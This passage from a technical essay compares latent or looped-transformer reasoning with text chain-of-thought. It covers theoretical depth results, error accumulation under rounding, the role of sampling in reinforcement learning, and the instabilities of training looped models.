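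The measure can also be misleading within one method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high, mostly because each of its layers repeats a small normalisation many times. The normalisation has only 16 numbers as input and no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. Redwood considers the high score a result of a flaw in the definition.

Ordinary transformers gain depth slowly, by about 22% a year on Redwood's estimate. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. At 22% a year, ordinary transformers would take about seven years to gain as much depth as four loops add, and more than thirty to gain as much as 1,000 continuous thoughts add. Companies already discuss the depth of their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, has said that the depth of its Astra model is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

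### Searching many paths with one vector

If latent reasoning doesn't add total depth for the same delay, its theoretical advantage has to come from doing more in each step. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a problem where this seems to happen. The model receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to decide which destination can be reached from the starting point.

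They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve this with $D$ continuous thoughts, where $D$ is the number of moves between the two points that are furthest apart. The first vector represents the starting point. On each pass, attention finds every link that begins at a point already in the vector, and the model adds the points those links lead to. After five passes, the vector is a blend of all the points within five moves of the start.

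In the best known result for reasoning in text, a transformer of fixed depth needs a number of tokens proportional to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of points. For a map of 100 towns that are at most ten moves apart, that is on the order of 10,000 tokens, compared with ten continuous thoughts.

The proof requires all token embeddings to be perpendicular to one another, so that the model can pick each town out of the blend. This takes at least one dimension per token, and the construction sets aside three blocks of that size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each vector would need more than 150,000 numbers, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096. Real embeddings are at best nearly perpendicular, so a blend becomes harder to read as more towns are added.

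More importantly, the 10,000 tokens are an upper limit on how many the problem requires. The figure comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's general method for imitating an algorithm, and *Reasoning by Superposition* acknowledges that a shorter chain might also work. Later papers sometimes omit this qualification. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) says the problem "would otherwise require quadratically many" written steps, but nobody has proved that it needs that many.

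The problem also doesn't need a long latent chain. Merrill and Sabharwal have since shown that a transformer can solve it in one pass if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of points. An ordinary model with many layers might therefore search a modest-sized map without a text or latent chain.

Some evidence suggests that small models can learn the method. Zhu and Hao's team trained a two-layer model to use continuous thoughts, and it did better on this task than a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps. The two-layer model's vectors came to hold several search paths at once, even though the training examples showed only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training can produce such vectors, but only for the same graph problem. These results don't establish whether trained language models also hold several paths at once.

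### Loops that reproduce written steps

Saunshi's team proved more generally that a looped transformer can reproduce $m$ steps of written reasoning with $m$ loops. The model starts with blank positions after the question and, in effect, fills in one more on each loop. The proof assumes a fixed input length and a looped model somewhat wider than the one it imitates. It also covers only written reasoning in which the model chooses each token without randomness.

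The theorem shows that loops can match text, but a model that follows the construction literally needs far more computation. An ordinary transformer processes a 1,000-token question once, then one new position for each token it writes, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning bring the total to about 2,000 positions. The looped model processes all 2,000 positions on each of 1,000 loops, or two million in total. Loops save computation only if the model uses them for more than copying a chain of text step by step.

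In simple cases, models do learn to use loops well. On the letter-hopping task, one layer run six times reached 99.5% accuracy, almost the same as six separate layers. Saunshi and colleagues also trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers without showing them any intermediate steps. A single layer run once got none right, but a single layer run 12 times reached 99.6%. These tasks apparently need depth much more than they need many parameters.

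Longer hidden computations may be harder to learn. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which a model writes only one of every $L$ steps as a token and computes the rest in its loops. Next-token training does not directly supervise the steps in between, so as $L$ grows, the written examples contain less of the computation the model has to learn. The paper suggests supervising some of the hidden states directly.

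### Fewer steps for parallel problems

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) is the most thorough theoretical comparison. It represents a problem as a graph in which each node is a small calculation that uses the results of earlier nodes. A text model can work through the graph one node at a time, so the number of tokens it needs is proportional to the number of nodes. A latent model can calculate all the nodes at the same level together, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to the graph's depth, which is its number of levels. For example, a graph that combines 1,024 numbers in pairs until one remains has 1,023 nodes but only ten levels.

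Xu and Sato compared both kinds of model with the same number of steps to prove that latent reasoning has an advantage. The class TCᵏ extends TC⁰ by letting the depth of the circuit grow with the $k$th power of $\log n$. They proved that with about $\log^k n$ steps, looped transformers and Coconut can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of tokens, a text model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

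How much serial depth a short chain adds can depend on its bandwidth. The number of possible chains of about $\log n$ tokens is only some power of $n$. A circuit of fixed depth can test all of them at once and keep the one the transformer would have written, so the chain adds nothing to what a fixed depth can do. A chain of vectors has far too many possibilities for a circuit to test this way.

The advantage depends on several assumptions:

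- TCᵏ must really contain more than TCᵏ⁻¹. Most researchers expect this, but nobody has proved it.
- There may be a different model for each input length, and its vectors may become wider as the input grows. In the graph construction, the latent model's parameters can grow with the number of nodes, while the text model's don't have to.
- One loop counts the same as one token, although a loop recomputes every position.

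Xu and Sato defend the last assumption by arguing about delay. When a model writes a token, the chip spends much of its time fetching the cache from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units partly idle. A loop does more arithmetic but keeps those units busy, so Xu and Sato expect it to take about as long as writing a token. Their argument is weaker for cost, because a company that serves many users at once can fill the idle units with other users' requests.

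In their experiments, looped models needed far fewer steps on most tasks. The table shows selected results for small models trained on each task. The written steps come from known algorithms.

| Task | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Composing a long series of group operations | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps |
| Finding whether two points in a graph connect | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100% with 64 steps |
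| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Finding the cheapest way to edit one string into another | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

The text models scored best on the last task. Their accuracy on that task and on arithmetic was still rising at 64 steps, the most that Xu and Sato report. The experiments also don't cover continuous thoughts. Xu and Sato found looped transformers easier to train than Coconut and used them to represent latent reasoning as a whole.

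### Where randomness favours text

Xu and Sato's other main result favours text. A model writing a chain of thought usually samples its tokens, so it can run algorithms that rely on random choices. Under their definition, a latent model samples only its output tokens, and its hidden steps are the same for a given input.

Randomness can help estimate how many solutions a problem has. For example, a formula might be true if any one of several conditions holds, such as "A and B are both true, or C is false". With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one, but a well-designed random sample can give a good estimate of how many make the formula true. A text model could write down random cases, check each one and keep a tally.

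The theorem is about estimating a count to within any chosen percentage, at any chosen level of confidence below 100%, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the percentage smaller. Xu and Sato proved that for some counting problems a text model can do this and a latent model can't. The same holds for drawing solutions at random with the right probabilities. Text models also did better on both kinds of task in their experiments.

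This result assumes that efficient randomized algorithms can solve some of these counting problems that no efficient deterministic algorithm can. The assumption is doubtful, because many complexity theorists expect every efficient randomized algorithm to have a deterministic counterpart that is only modestly slower. If the strong form of that conjecture is true, the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't establish any difference.

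Even if the assumption is true, a designer could easily remove the limitation by feeding random numbers into the hidden steps or adding noise to the vectors. The result shows that sampling is useful, but not that the samples have to be words.

### Is latent reasoning strictly more powerful?

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* claims that flexible hidden computation can do everything a chain of thought can, and sometimes do it more efficiently. These theorems don't support the stronger claim that latent reasoning could eventually solve problems that text can't.

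With unlimited steps, a text model can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no latent design that runs on an ordinary computer can compute more. A looped transformer may be weaker. If it has a fixed number of positions and stores each number with a fixed number of bits, it has only finitely many possible states and must eventually repeat one. A text model gains memory with every token it writes. Coconut does too, because each continuous thought adds a position. Designers can also give a looped model blank positions to work in, and *Bridging the Gap* reports that loops and blank positions together are more capable than either alone.

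With polynomially many steps, text models can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A latent model of ordinary size that takes polynomially many steps also runs in polynomial time, so it can't solve any others. Apart from tasks that need randomness, both approaches can eventually solve the same problems.

The advantage Xu and Sato prove for latent reasoning applies when the number of steps is much smaller than the input length, growing only as a power of its logarithm. For a 500-token question, the logarithm is about nine and its square about 80. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for a question that long. Latent reasoning might still be much faster with such long chains, but no theorem discussed here shows that text would need more steps.

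The advantage should also be greatest on problems with many calculations that can run in parallel, such as searching a map or evaluating a long expression. If each step depends on the one before, as in running a program, the graph is about as deep as it is large, and vectors save little over tokens. The theorems therefore favour latent reasoning mainly on parallel problems, although its supporters usually cite serial depth as the reason to expect it to outperform reasoning in text.

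## Does choosing discrete words help the reasoning?

Losing information when sampling a token may also be useful, although the arguments so far treat it as a problem the model has to work around. Choosing a word discards small errors along with everything else in the hidden state, and choosing it at random lets a model attempt the same problem in different ways.

### How rounding removes errors

Suppose a model keeps a running count as a number in its hidden state. The correct count is always a whole number, but each step adds an error of 0.05 and multiplies the errors from earlier steps by some factor $L$. If the model writes the count as a token, it rounds to the nearest whole number, so the next step starts with no error. If it feeds the hidden state back instead, the errors add up.

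| Steps | Rounded at each step | Fed back, $L = 0.8$ | Fed back, $L = 1$ | Fed back, $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 9.33 |

The count is wrong once the error passes 0.5. With $L = 1.2$ this happens at the seventh step, and with $L = 0.8$ it never happens.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a general version. If each step adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ numbers in a vector, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is

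$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert E_M \rVert^2\right] = \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2.$$

They conclude correctly that errors accumulate even in stable networks, but if $L$ is below 1, the total never exceeds $d\sigma^2/(1 - L^2)$. For $L = 0.8$, this limit is about 2.8 times the squared error of a single step, however long the chain. The formula is better read as an upper limit, because they define $L$ as the most that a step can enlarge any difference, and a real network enlarges some differences and shrinks others.

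To test the idea, Zou and colleagues added random noise to two versions of GPT-2, one that reasoned in text and one that used six continuous thoughts, as in Coconut. The text model's accuracy stayed flat until the noise was strong enough to change its tokens, and then fell sharply. The latent model's accuracy fell as soon as any noise was added. The test shows that the latent model is more sensitive to added noise, but it doesn't measure how much error the model produces by itself.

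Rounding only helps with small errors. If the hidden state has drifted from 3 to 3.6, the model writes "4", and every later step treats 4 as exact. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that such errors build up in text too. They trained small language models to write out the steps of standard graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest route through a network. They then compared each model's predictions when it was given the correct earlier steps with its predictions when it was given the steps it had written itself. The gap grew faster than linearly with the number of steps.

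Still, a wrong token may be easier to correct than a wrong vector. A model can reread "4", check it against the question and write a correction, but nothing in a slightly wrong vector marks which part is the error.

### Can a network absorb its own errors?

One reply to the error argument is that ordinary transformers work without rounding the hidden states between layers. A 96-layer model passes unrounded vectors through all its layers, and forcing it to choose a word after every tenth layer would presumably make it worse.

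But in a text model, an error can pass through at most 96 layers before it has to go through a token, even if it travels through the key-value cache. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, an error could pass through 96,000 layers without any rounding. The comparison with layers shows that a model doesn't need to round often, but leaves open whether it could do without rounding altogether.

A better reply is that training can push $L$ below 1, so that the network corrects its own errors. Li and colleagues proved that this happens for a simple transformer that learns to estimate the coefficients of a function from examples. Each step moves the estimate closer to the right answer, so a small error at one step shrinks at the next. But many calculations don't correct themselves this way. For example, a running count doesn't tend to return to the correct value after an error.

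Some evidence comes from recurrent models, an alternative to transformers. These models carry a state of fixed size from each token to the next, and they often fail on texts longer than those in their training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute this to training that covers only some of the states a long text can produce. About 500 extra training steps with a wider range of states (0.1% of the pretraining budget) extended the usable length from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. However, these models read a new, exact token at each step, while a chain of continuous thoughts builds only on its own output.

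Looped transformers are closer to that situation, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that they can run for more loops than they were trained on, but that their hidden states degrade at extreme lengths. The network does little to correct local errors, so they persist and accumulate.

If errors grew much faster in vectors than in text, latent models should lose more accuracy than text models on longer problems. Li and colleagues trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five graph algorithms and two symbolic puzzles, then tested them on inputs of the training length and 10% longer. Average accuracy across the seven tasks fell from 70.9% to 47.1% with text reasoning and from 72.1% to 47.3% with Coconut. Results varied by task. On one shortest-path algorithm, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.9% with Coconut, but only from 75.3%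 to 47.2% with text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found that its latent method handled longer inputs better than text reasoning did on tasks that require tracking a changing state. Neither result suggests that feeding back vectors must fail on longer problems, although Li and colleagues lengthened the inputs by only 10%.

### The same network with and without rounding

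To isolate the effect of rounding, researchers would need to train the same network with and without it and test both versions on much longer problems. They would also need to train both to recover from errors, since the best reply to the error argument is that a continuous network can learn to recover.

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran most of this experiment in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. Their problems are lists of equations such as $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, in which each variable depends on earlier ones. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every value is a whole number from 0 to 22. They trained small models on problems with up to 32 variables and tested them on problems with up to 128. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got every value right.

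Their looped transformer solves one more level of the equations on each loop. In the continuous version, the hidden states pass unchanged from one loop to the next. In the rounded version, the model picks the most likely symbols at every position after each loop, including a value for each variable, and starts the next loop from fresh embeddings of those symbols. Both versions learned from the correct intermediate values.

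An ordinary transformer that wrote out its reasoning handled about 40 variables before its accuracy collapsed. The continuous looped model did better, but became less accurate as the problems grew. The rounded model did better still. Corrupting some of its values during training taught it to repair mistakes, and it was then almost perfect at every problem size.

This is good evidence that rounding helps on exact arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a model has to reason in words. The rounded model keeps a symbol for every position in the problem and updates all of them on each loop, so it carries far more between steps than a single token. It also beat the model that wrote text. A latent reasoner could therefore use discrete symbols and still carry more information between steps than ordinary text allows.

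The experiment also leaves part of the dispute open. Altabaa and colleagues trained only the rounded model to repair corrupted values, so we don't know how well a continuous model would do with the same training. Rounding let them train each loop on the previous loop's correct result, which may explain some of the improvement. Many steps in ordinary reasoning, such as judging whether a proof strategy looks promising, have no exact value to round to.

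Rounding can do serious harm when a network has not learned to use the rounded values. *STEPQuant* (2026) studied recurrent models with states compressed to save memory. When a Kimi model stored every number in its state with only 4 bits, its accuracy on two mathematics competitions fell almost to zero, and it wrote more than 63,000 tokens per problem on average, close to the limit of 65,536. Tokens are useful values to round to because the model learned their meanings during pretraining.

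### Why different attempts are useful

Text reasoning also benefits from the randomness of sampling. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. Best-of-N selection uses this by generating several answers and picking the best with a checker. Majority voting picks the most common answer without a checker, which works when the wrong answers differ from one another.

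A model that feeds back its hidden state produces the same chain of thoughts every time it receives the same question. It can still sample the words of its answer, but every answer would follow from the same line of reasoning. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) makes the same objection to basic soft tokens. Because a given text always produces the same blend of words, the model never tries a different path, which limits how much it can learn by trial and error.

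One possible defence is that a model reasoning with vectors can follow several paths at once, so it needs fewer attempts. Gozeten and colleagues compared their blending models with Coconut and with reasoning in text on two tasks. One was the plus-and-minus puzzle described earlier, and the other was ProsQA, which asks which of two destinations can be reached through a set of links.

| Method | Sign puzzle | ProsQA |
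|---|---|---|
| Blended states | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Coconut | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Written steps | 84.9% | 68.5% |
| No reasoning | 68.4% | 54.9% |

In a separate test on the sign puzzle, the text model needed several attempts to come close to what the blended model achieved in one. Some of that advantage may come from the blended model's richer training, which supplied the correct blend at every step.

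### Why reinforcement learning needs probabilities

Reinforcement learning depends on different attempts even more directly. Let $p_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ makes attempt $a$, and let $R(a)$ be the reward for that attempt. The model's average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a p_\theta(a) R(a).$$

To improve the model, training has to find out how $J$ changes when the weights change. The reward usually comes from an outside checker that marks the answer right or wrong, and training can't calculate a gradient through that. It can only change how likely each attempt is. Since $\nabla p = p \nabla \log p$,

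$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a p_\theta(a)\, R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a).$$

The right side is an average over the model's own attempts, so training can estimate it by sampling some of them. This also requires the log-probability of each attempt, which is easy to calculate for text because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods.

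For example, suppose a model chooses "add" with probability 0.6 and "subtract" with probability 0.4, and only "add" earns a reward of 1. As the score for "add" rises, the log-probability of "add" rises at a rate of 0.4 and that of "subtract" falls at a rate of 0.6. The gradient of the expected reward is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 × (−0.6) = 0.24. Because this is positive, training makes "add" more likely, without an explanation of why "add" was right.

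If the model feeds back a fixed vector instead, that vector has probability 1 whatever the weights are. Its log-probability is always zero, so it adds nothing to the gradient. In GRPO, a popular method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question, if all the attempts are identical, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

Training can still adjust the vectors indirectly, because they affect the probabilities of the words in the final answer. But it has to trace the effect of each word back through the whole latent chain. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) says that Coconut's training already has to do this, and that it severely limits computation. Tracing back through the chain can also make the gradients unstable. And training would still compare different answers from the same chain of thoughts rather than different ways of thinking about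 the problem.

### Putting the randomness back

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the vector. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* does this by computing a soft token and adding normally distributed noise before feeding it to the model. If $\mu$ is the soft token, $z$ is the noisy version and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, the log-probability density of $z$ is

$$\log p(z) = -\frac{\lVert z - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

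Training can now treat each noisy vector as a choice. When an attempt succeeds, training moves $\mu$ towards the vectors the model sampled in that attempt.

Noise can also push a vector into a region that the model has never learned to interpret. *SofT-GRPO* uses Gumbel sampling, which randomises the weights in the blend instead of the vector itself. For each candidate word, it adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the log of the word's probability. Choosing the word with the highest total would be equivalent to ordinary sampling, but the method instead passes the totals through a softmax to produce random weights for the blend.

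Suppose "add" has probability 0.6, "subtract" has probability 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.2. Adding each random number to the natural log of the word's probability gives −0.41 and 0.28, so the new blend is 33% "add" and 67% "subtract". The next attempt would draw different numbers and might favour "add". Every blend is an average of real word embeddings, although some averages may be unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

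Gozeten and colleagues instead use multiplexed tokens, which average several sampled tokens. Suppose the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4. If it draws "add", "add" and "subtract", the next input is two-thirds "add" and one-third "subtract", and the probability of that sequence of draws is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. Because this probability can be calculated, training can use the same formula as for text. They also tried sampling the weights of the blend directly. Reinforcement learning improved their small models beyond what supervised training had achieved on the sign puzzle, ProsQA and a similar logic task.

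Results from larger models are more mixed. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* applied its method to Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. According to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), which proposes a related method, the training improved scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, but the models did best when they used ordinary tokens at test time. Soft tokens may therefore help models explore during training without being a better way to reason afterwards.

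These methods supply the randomness that latent models lacked in Xu and Sato's theorem about approximate counting. But the kind of randomness also matters. Sampling "however" instead of "so" can change an argument's direction while still leaving the model a sensible sentence to continue. Random noise spread over thousands of numbers is less likely to change the direction without also damaging the calculation.

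### The trade-off between exploration and precision

Zou and colleagues argue that any reasoning system must trade off exploring alternatives against calculating precisely. They measure certainty with the Symbolic Index, the probability a model gives to its most likely next token. They prove that a high index protects against noise because it guarantees a gap between the scores of the top two tokens. The gap is at least 4.6 at an index of 0.99 and at least 0.4 at an index of 0.6. But a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token can't spread it evenly over the alternatives, so a high index also means less exploration.

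They use this to explain Coconut's original results. On GSM8K, a set of elementary math problems, text reasoning scored 42.9% and Coconut 34.1%. On ProsQA, text reasoning scored 77.5% and Coconut 97.0%. Coconut's index was low on both, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA. Added noise also did more damage on GSM8K, as we would expect if arithmetic needs more precision than search.

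The explanation is plausible, but Coconut may have scored lower on GSM8K simply because it had fewer steps in which to calculate. It used only about a third as many tokens as the text model. The index also may not be a good measure of what a continuous thought contains. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened on individual steps in Coconut and a similar system, and found that the output begins to favour an answer well before the hidden states settle on one.

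The theory also understates how much text models explore. It assumes they are nearly certain at every step, and it analyses one chain at a time. A text model that gives "subtract" a 40% chance will try subtraction in about 40% of its attempts. Entropy measurements by Wang and colleagues also showed that certainty varies a great deal within a single chain. Zou and colleagues recommend that future systems adjust their certainty to the task, which text models already do to some extent from one token to the next.

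## Why is latent reasoning harder to train?

The theorems about serial depth prove that suitable weights exist for a latent reasoner, but developers still have to find them at a price they can afford. Feeding hidden states forward makes this harder because the computer has to work through each training text in order, and the signal used to adjust the weights has to travel back through a much longer chain of calculations.

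### The parallelism trade-off

When a transformer generates text, it has to finish token 500 before it can begin token 501. During pretraining it can process both at once, because the text already exists and supplies the true token 500, whatever the model would have generated there. The computer looks up the embeddings of all the tokens, runs layer 1 at every position at once, then does the same for layer 2, and so on. Attention allows this because layer 2 at position 501 uses only layer 1's outputs at that position and earlier ones. A 96-layer model therefore processes a 4,096-token text in 96 consecutive layer steps.

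Now suppose each position also needs the final hidden state of the position before it. Nobody can look up these states in advance, because they depend on the model's current weights. Layer 1 at position 2 has to wait for layer 96 at position 1, so the same text takes 96 × 4,096 = 393,216 consecutive layer steps. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes this as a trade-off between parallel training and more expressive forward passes. The trade-off arises whenever the computation at one position depends on a nonlinear transformation of the previous position's hidden state.

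Both models do about the same amount of arithmetic, but computers do it far less efficiently when they must process positions one after another. In an ordinary transformer, a chip that has fetched a layer's weights from memory can apply them to 4,096 positions at once. In the recurrent model, it can apply them to only one position per text. Developers can use the chips more fully by processing thousands of texts in parallel, but each text still requires just as many sequential steps. If each layer step took ten microseconds, a forward pass over 4,096 tokens would last about four seconds. With a backward pass of the same length, a million training updates would take three months. For texts of 131,072 tokens, they would take eight years.

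Most latent designs avoid the worst of this. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, explains that looped models repeat computation along their depth, whereas older recurrent networks carried a state from one token to the next. All positions can therefore go through the first loop together, then the second. Coconut carries a state between positions, but only during its latent phase. With six continuous thoughts, the first pass processes the question and produces the first thought, the next five produce the other thoughts, and the seventh processes the last thought and the whole answer.

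| Design, with 96 layers and a 4,096-token text | Consecutive layer steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 96 |
| All layers looped four times | 384 |
| Six continuous thoughts, the rest in text | 672 |
| Hidden state fed forward at every position | 393,216 |

The trade-off is therefore most severe for designs such as full-bandwidth transformers, which pass a state forward with every token, and for models that would reason in thousands of vectors. Looping has the more ordinary drawback of extra computation. Four loops take about four times the arithmetic of one, and training has to work backwards through every repetition. Raschka estimates that training a looped model takes about the same computing resources as training one with separate layers in place of the repeated ones.

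### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Developers train networks by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards to find how a small change in each weight would have affected it. At each step, the procedure multiplies by a factor that measures how strongly that step's output responds to its input. For a chain of $T$ hidden states, with $\ell$ for the error,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_0} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

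In a real network each factor is a matrix, but single numbers show the difficulty. If every factor is 0.99, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004, so the gradient carries almost no information about how to improve the first steps. If every factor is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a quirk in one training example can change the weights far too much. Shorter chains have the same problem when the factors are further from 1. With a factor of 2 per loop, the product is 512 after nine loops.

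Researchers have known about this problem for three decades. *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi, which showed that the gradient in a recurrent network shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps. *13 Arguments* takes this long history as evidence that the problem is hard, since an easy solution would probably have been found by now.

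Pretraining on text largely avoids the problem. The model is trained to predict each token in the text, and no gradient passes through the choice of a token. In a 96-layer model, gradients, like errors, can therefore pass through at most 96 layers with text, but through 96,000 with a chain of 1,000 continuous thoughts.

The best defence against accumulated errors is for each step to shrink small differences in the hidden state, but this shrinks the gradient by the same factors on the way back. If each step multiplies differences by 0.8, both an error and the gradient fall to about 1% of their original size after 20 steps. A network can partly avoid this by preserving differences in some directions while shrinking them in others, but it has to learn which directions matter from a gradient that may already be weak.

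### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a chosen threshold. Clipping prevents exploding gradients, but it adds a setting to tune and can't restore a gradient that has vanished.

Truncated backpropagation follows the gradient through only the last few steps and treats everything earlier as fixed, which also saves computation. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, and a forward and backward pass together take six. By that estimate, eight loops with gradients through only the last four take 4 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 32 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 48 with gradients through all eight.

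A backward pass that covers only the last few steps gives the model no direct training signal for its earlier steps. This does less harm in a looped transformer, where every loop uses the same weights, so training the last few loops can also improve the earlier ones. But Prairie and colleagues found a limit when they trained models with averages of between 4 and 32 loops while holding the length of the backward pass fixed. Validation loss, which measures prediction error on unseen text, fell from 2.477 with four loops to 2.453 with eight, then stayed between 2.456 and 2.458 up to 32. The extra loops used more computation without lowering the loss. The team therefore extends the backward pass to half the average number of loops, so it takes more computation as that average rises.

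Gates and normalisation control the hidden state itself. A gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a signal gets through, and normalisation rescales the state to a standard size. Gates made recurrent networks much easier to train from the late 1990s onwards. Normalisation is already standard in transformers, but Fu's team found that hidden states still grew out of control in looped models that used it in every layer. In Huginn, the eight-layer looped model from Tom Goldstein's team, hidden states collapsed in the first large training run, according to *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that training succeeded only after the developers changed the normalisation and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its earlier value. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so lowering it usually slows training.

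A fourth approach avoids recurrent pretraining. Developers train an ordinary transformer in parallel and then convert it by fine-tuning, as Hao's team did with Coconut. The model then has to learn a new way of working from much less data than it saw in pretraining. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers tried both routes, and Raschka reports that training the looped model from scratch worked better than converting a finished one.

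Developers can also train with a few loops and raise the number later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites Huginn, which rarely used 64 loops in training but could use them effectively afterwards. However, a model that Fu's team trained with nine loops became much worse when they ran it with twelve, and the Parcae models gained little from running more loops than they had averaged in training.

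### Parallel versions of recurrence

Some recurrences don't need to run in order. Suppose each state is a linear function of the one before, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. Substituting one step into the next gives

$$h_t = A_t A_{t-1} h_{t-2} + A_t b_{t-1} + b_t,$$

which has the same form but covers two steps. A computer can combine steps into pairs, then pairs into fours, just as the million helpers did with the numbered boxes, and cover 4,096 positions in 12 rounds. Mamba, a well-known alternative to the transformer, uses a linear recurrence of this kind.

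For a nonlinear recurrence, the computer can start with a guess for every hidden state, update all the states at once, each from the guess for the previous state, and repeat. After $k$ rounds the first $k$ states are exactly right, so computing all 4,096 states exactly could take 4,096 rounds. If the guesses converge much sooner, a few rounds give a good approximation.

Both methods sacrifice serial depth. If a dozen rounds are enough to compute every state, the chain wasn't doing thousands of steps of sequential reasoning. A parallel recurrence can still carry more information from one position to the next than a token does, so it may keep the benefit of bandwidth. But it can't combine fast parallel training with the very long hidden chains that attract many supporters to latent reasoning.

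### Why shared layers are unstable

Looping avoids most of the parallelism trade-off, so researchers have been most eager to scale up this design. Its main difficulty is that the same weights act many times. Wang and colleagues show that before training, the contributions that separate layers add to the hidden state point in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancel, so 64 contributions of equal size add up to about eight times one of them. When one layer runs 64 times, its contributions point in similar directions, and their total can grow in proportion to the number of loops. A change to the layer's weights also affects every loop.

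They fix this by dividing each contribution by the number of loops. The learning rate that worked best for their smallest model then stayed best with up to eight loops and 384 layers applied in sequence. Without such a rule, developers have to search for a new learning rate whenever they change the number of loops. According to Wang's team, that search was impractical for the developers of Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance. Ouro's developers instead chose a conservative learning rate, and they reduced the number of loops after seeing sudden jumps in the loss.

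Parcae addresses another source of growth. Many looped models also feed the original input back in at each loop, so the new state is

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the processed input, $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, and $R$ is the contribution of the transformer layers. If $A$ enlarges the state in some direction, repeated loops enlarge it again and again. In the runs that failed, training had produced such a matrix, and in those that succeeded it had not. Prairie and colleagues therefore built the model so that $A$ always shrinks the state. The original design trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, and the constrained one at all five. Some instability remained, with jumps in the loss appearing after 170,000 updates in larger runs until the team also normalised the input. Problems that appear so late are expensive, because developers may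 have to repeat most of the run.

### How many loops can training survive?

Fu's team compared three looped designs with 318 million parameters and 12 layers. The plain version passes each loop's output to the start of the next. The second also adds the original input at every loop. The third, their own redesign, gives every layer the previous loop's output. This output helps each layer choose what to retrieve through attention, but isn't added directly to the hidden state. The table shows average accuracy on five language tests.

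| Loops | Plain | Input added at each loop | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.7% | 43.2% | 41.5% |
| 6 | 37.3% | 42.0% | 42.9% |
| 9 | 24.9% | 42.7% | 43.4% |

The plain model got worse with six loops and collapsed with nine. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between, rose from 43 to 3,872. A smaller plain model, with 127 million parameters and six layers, got worse more gradually and collapsed with 12 loops. The redesign trained stably with 12 loops at both sizes.

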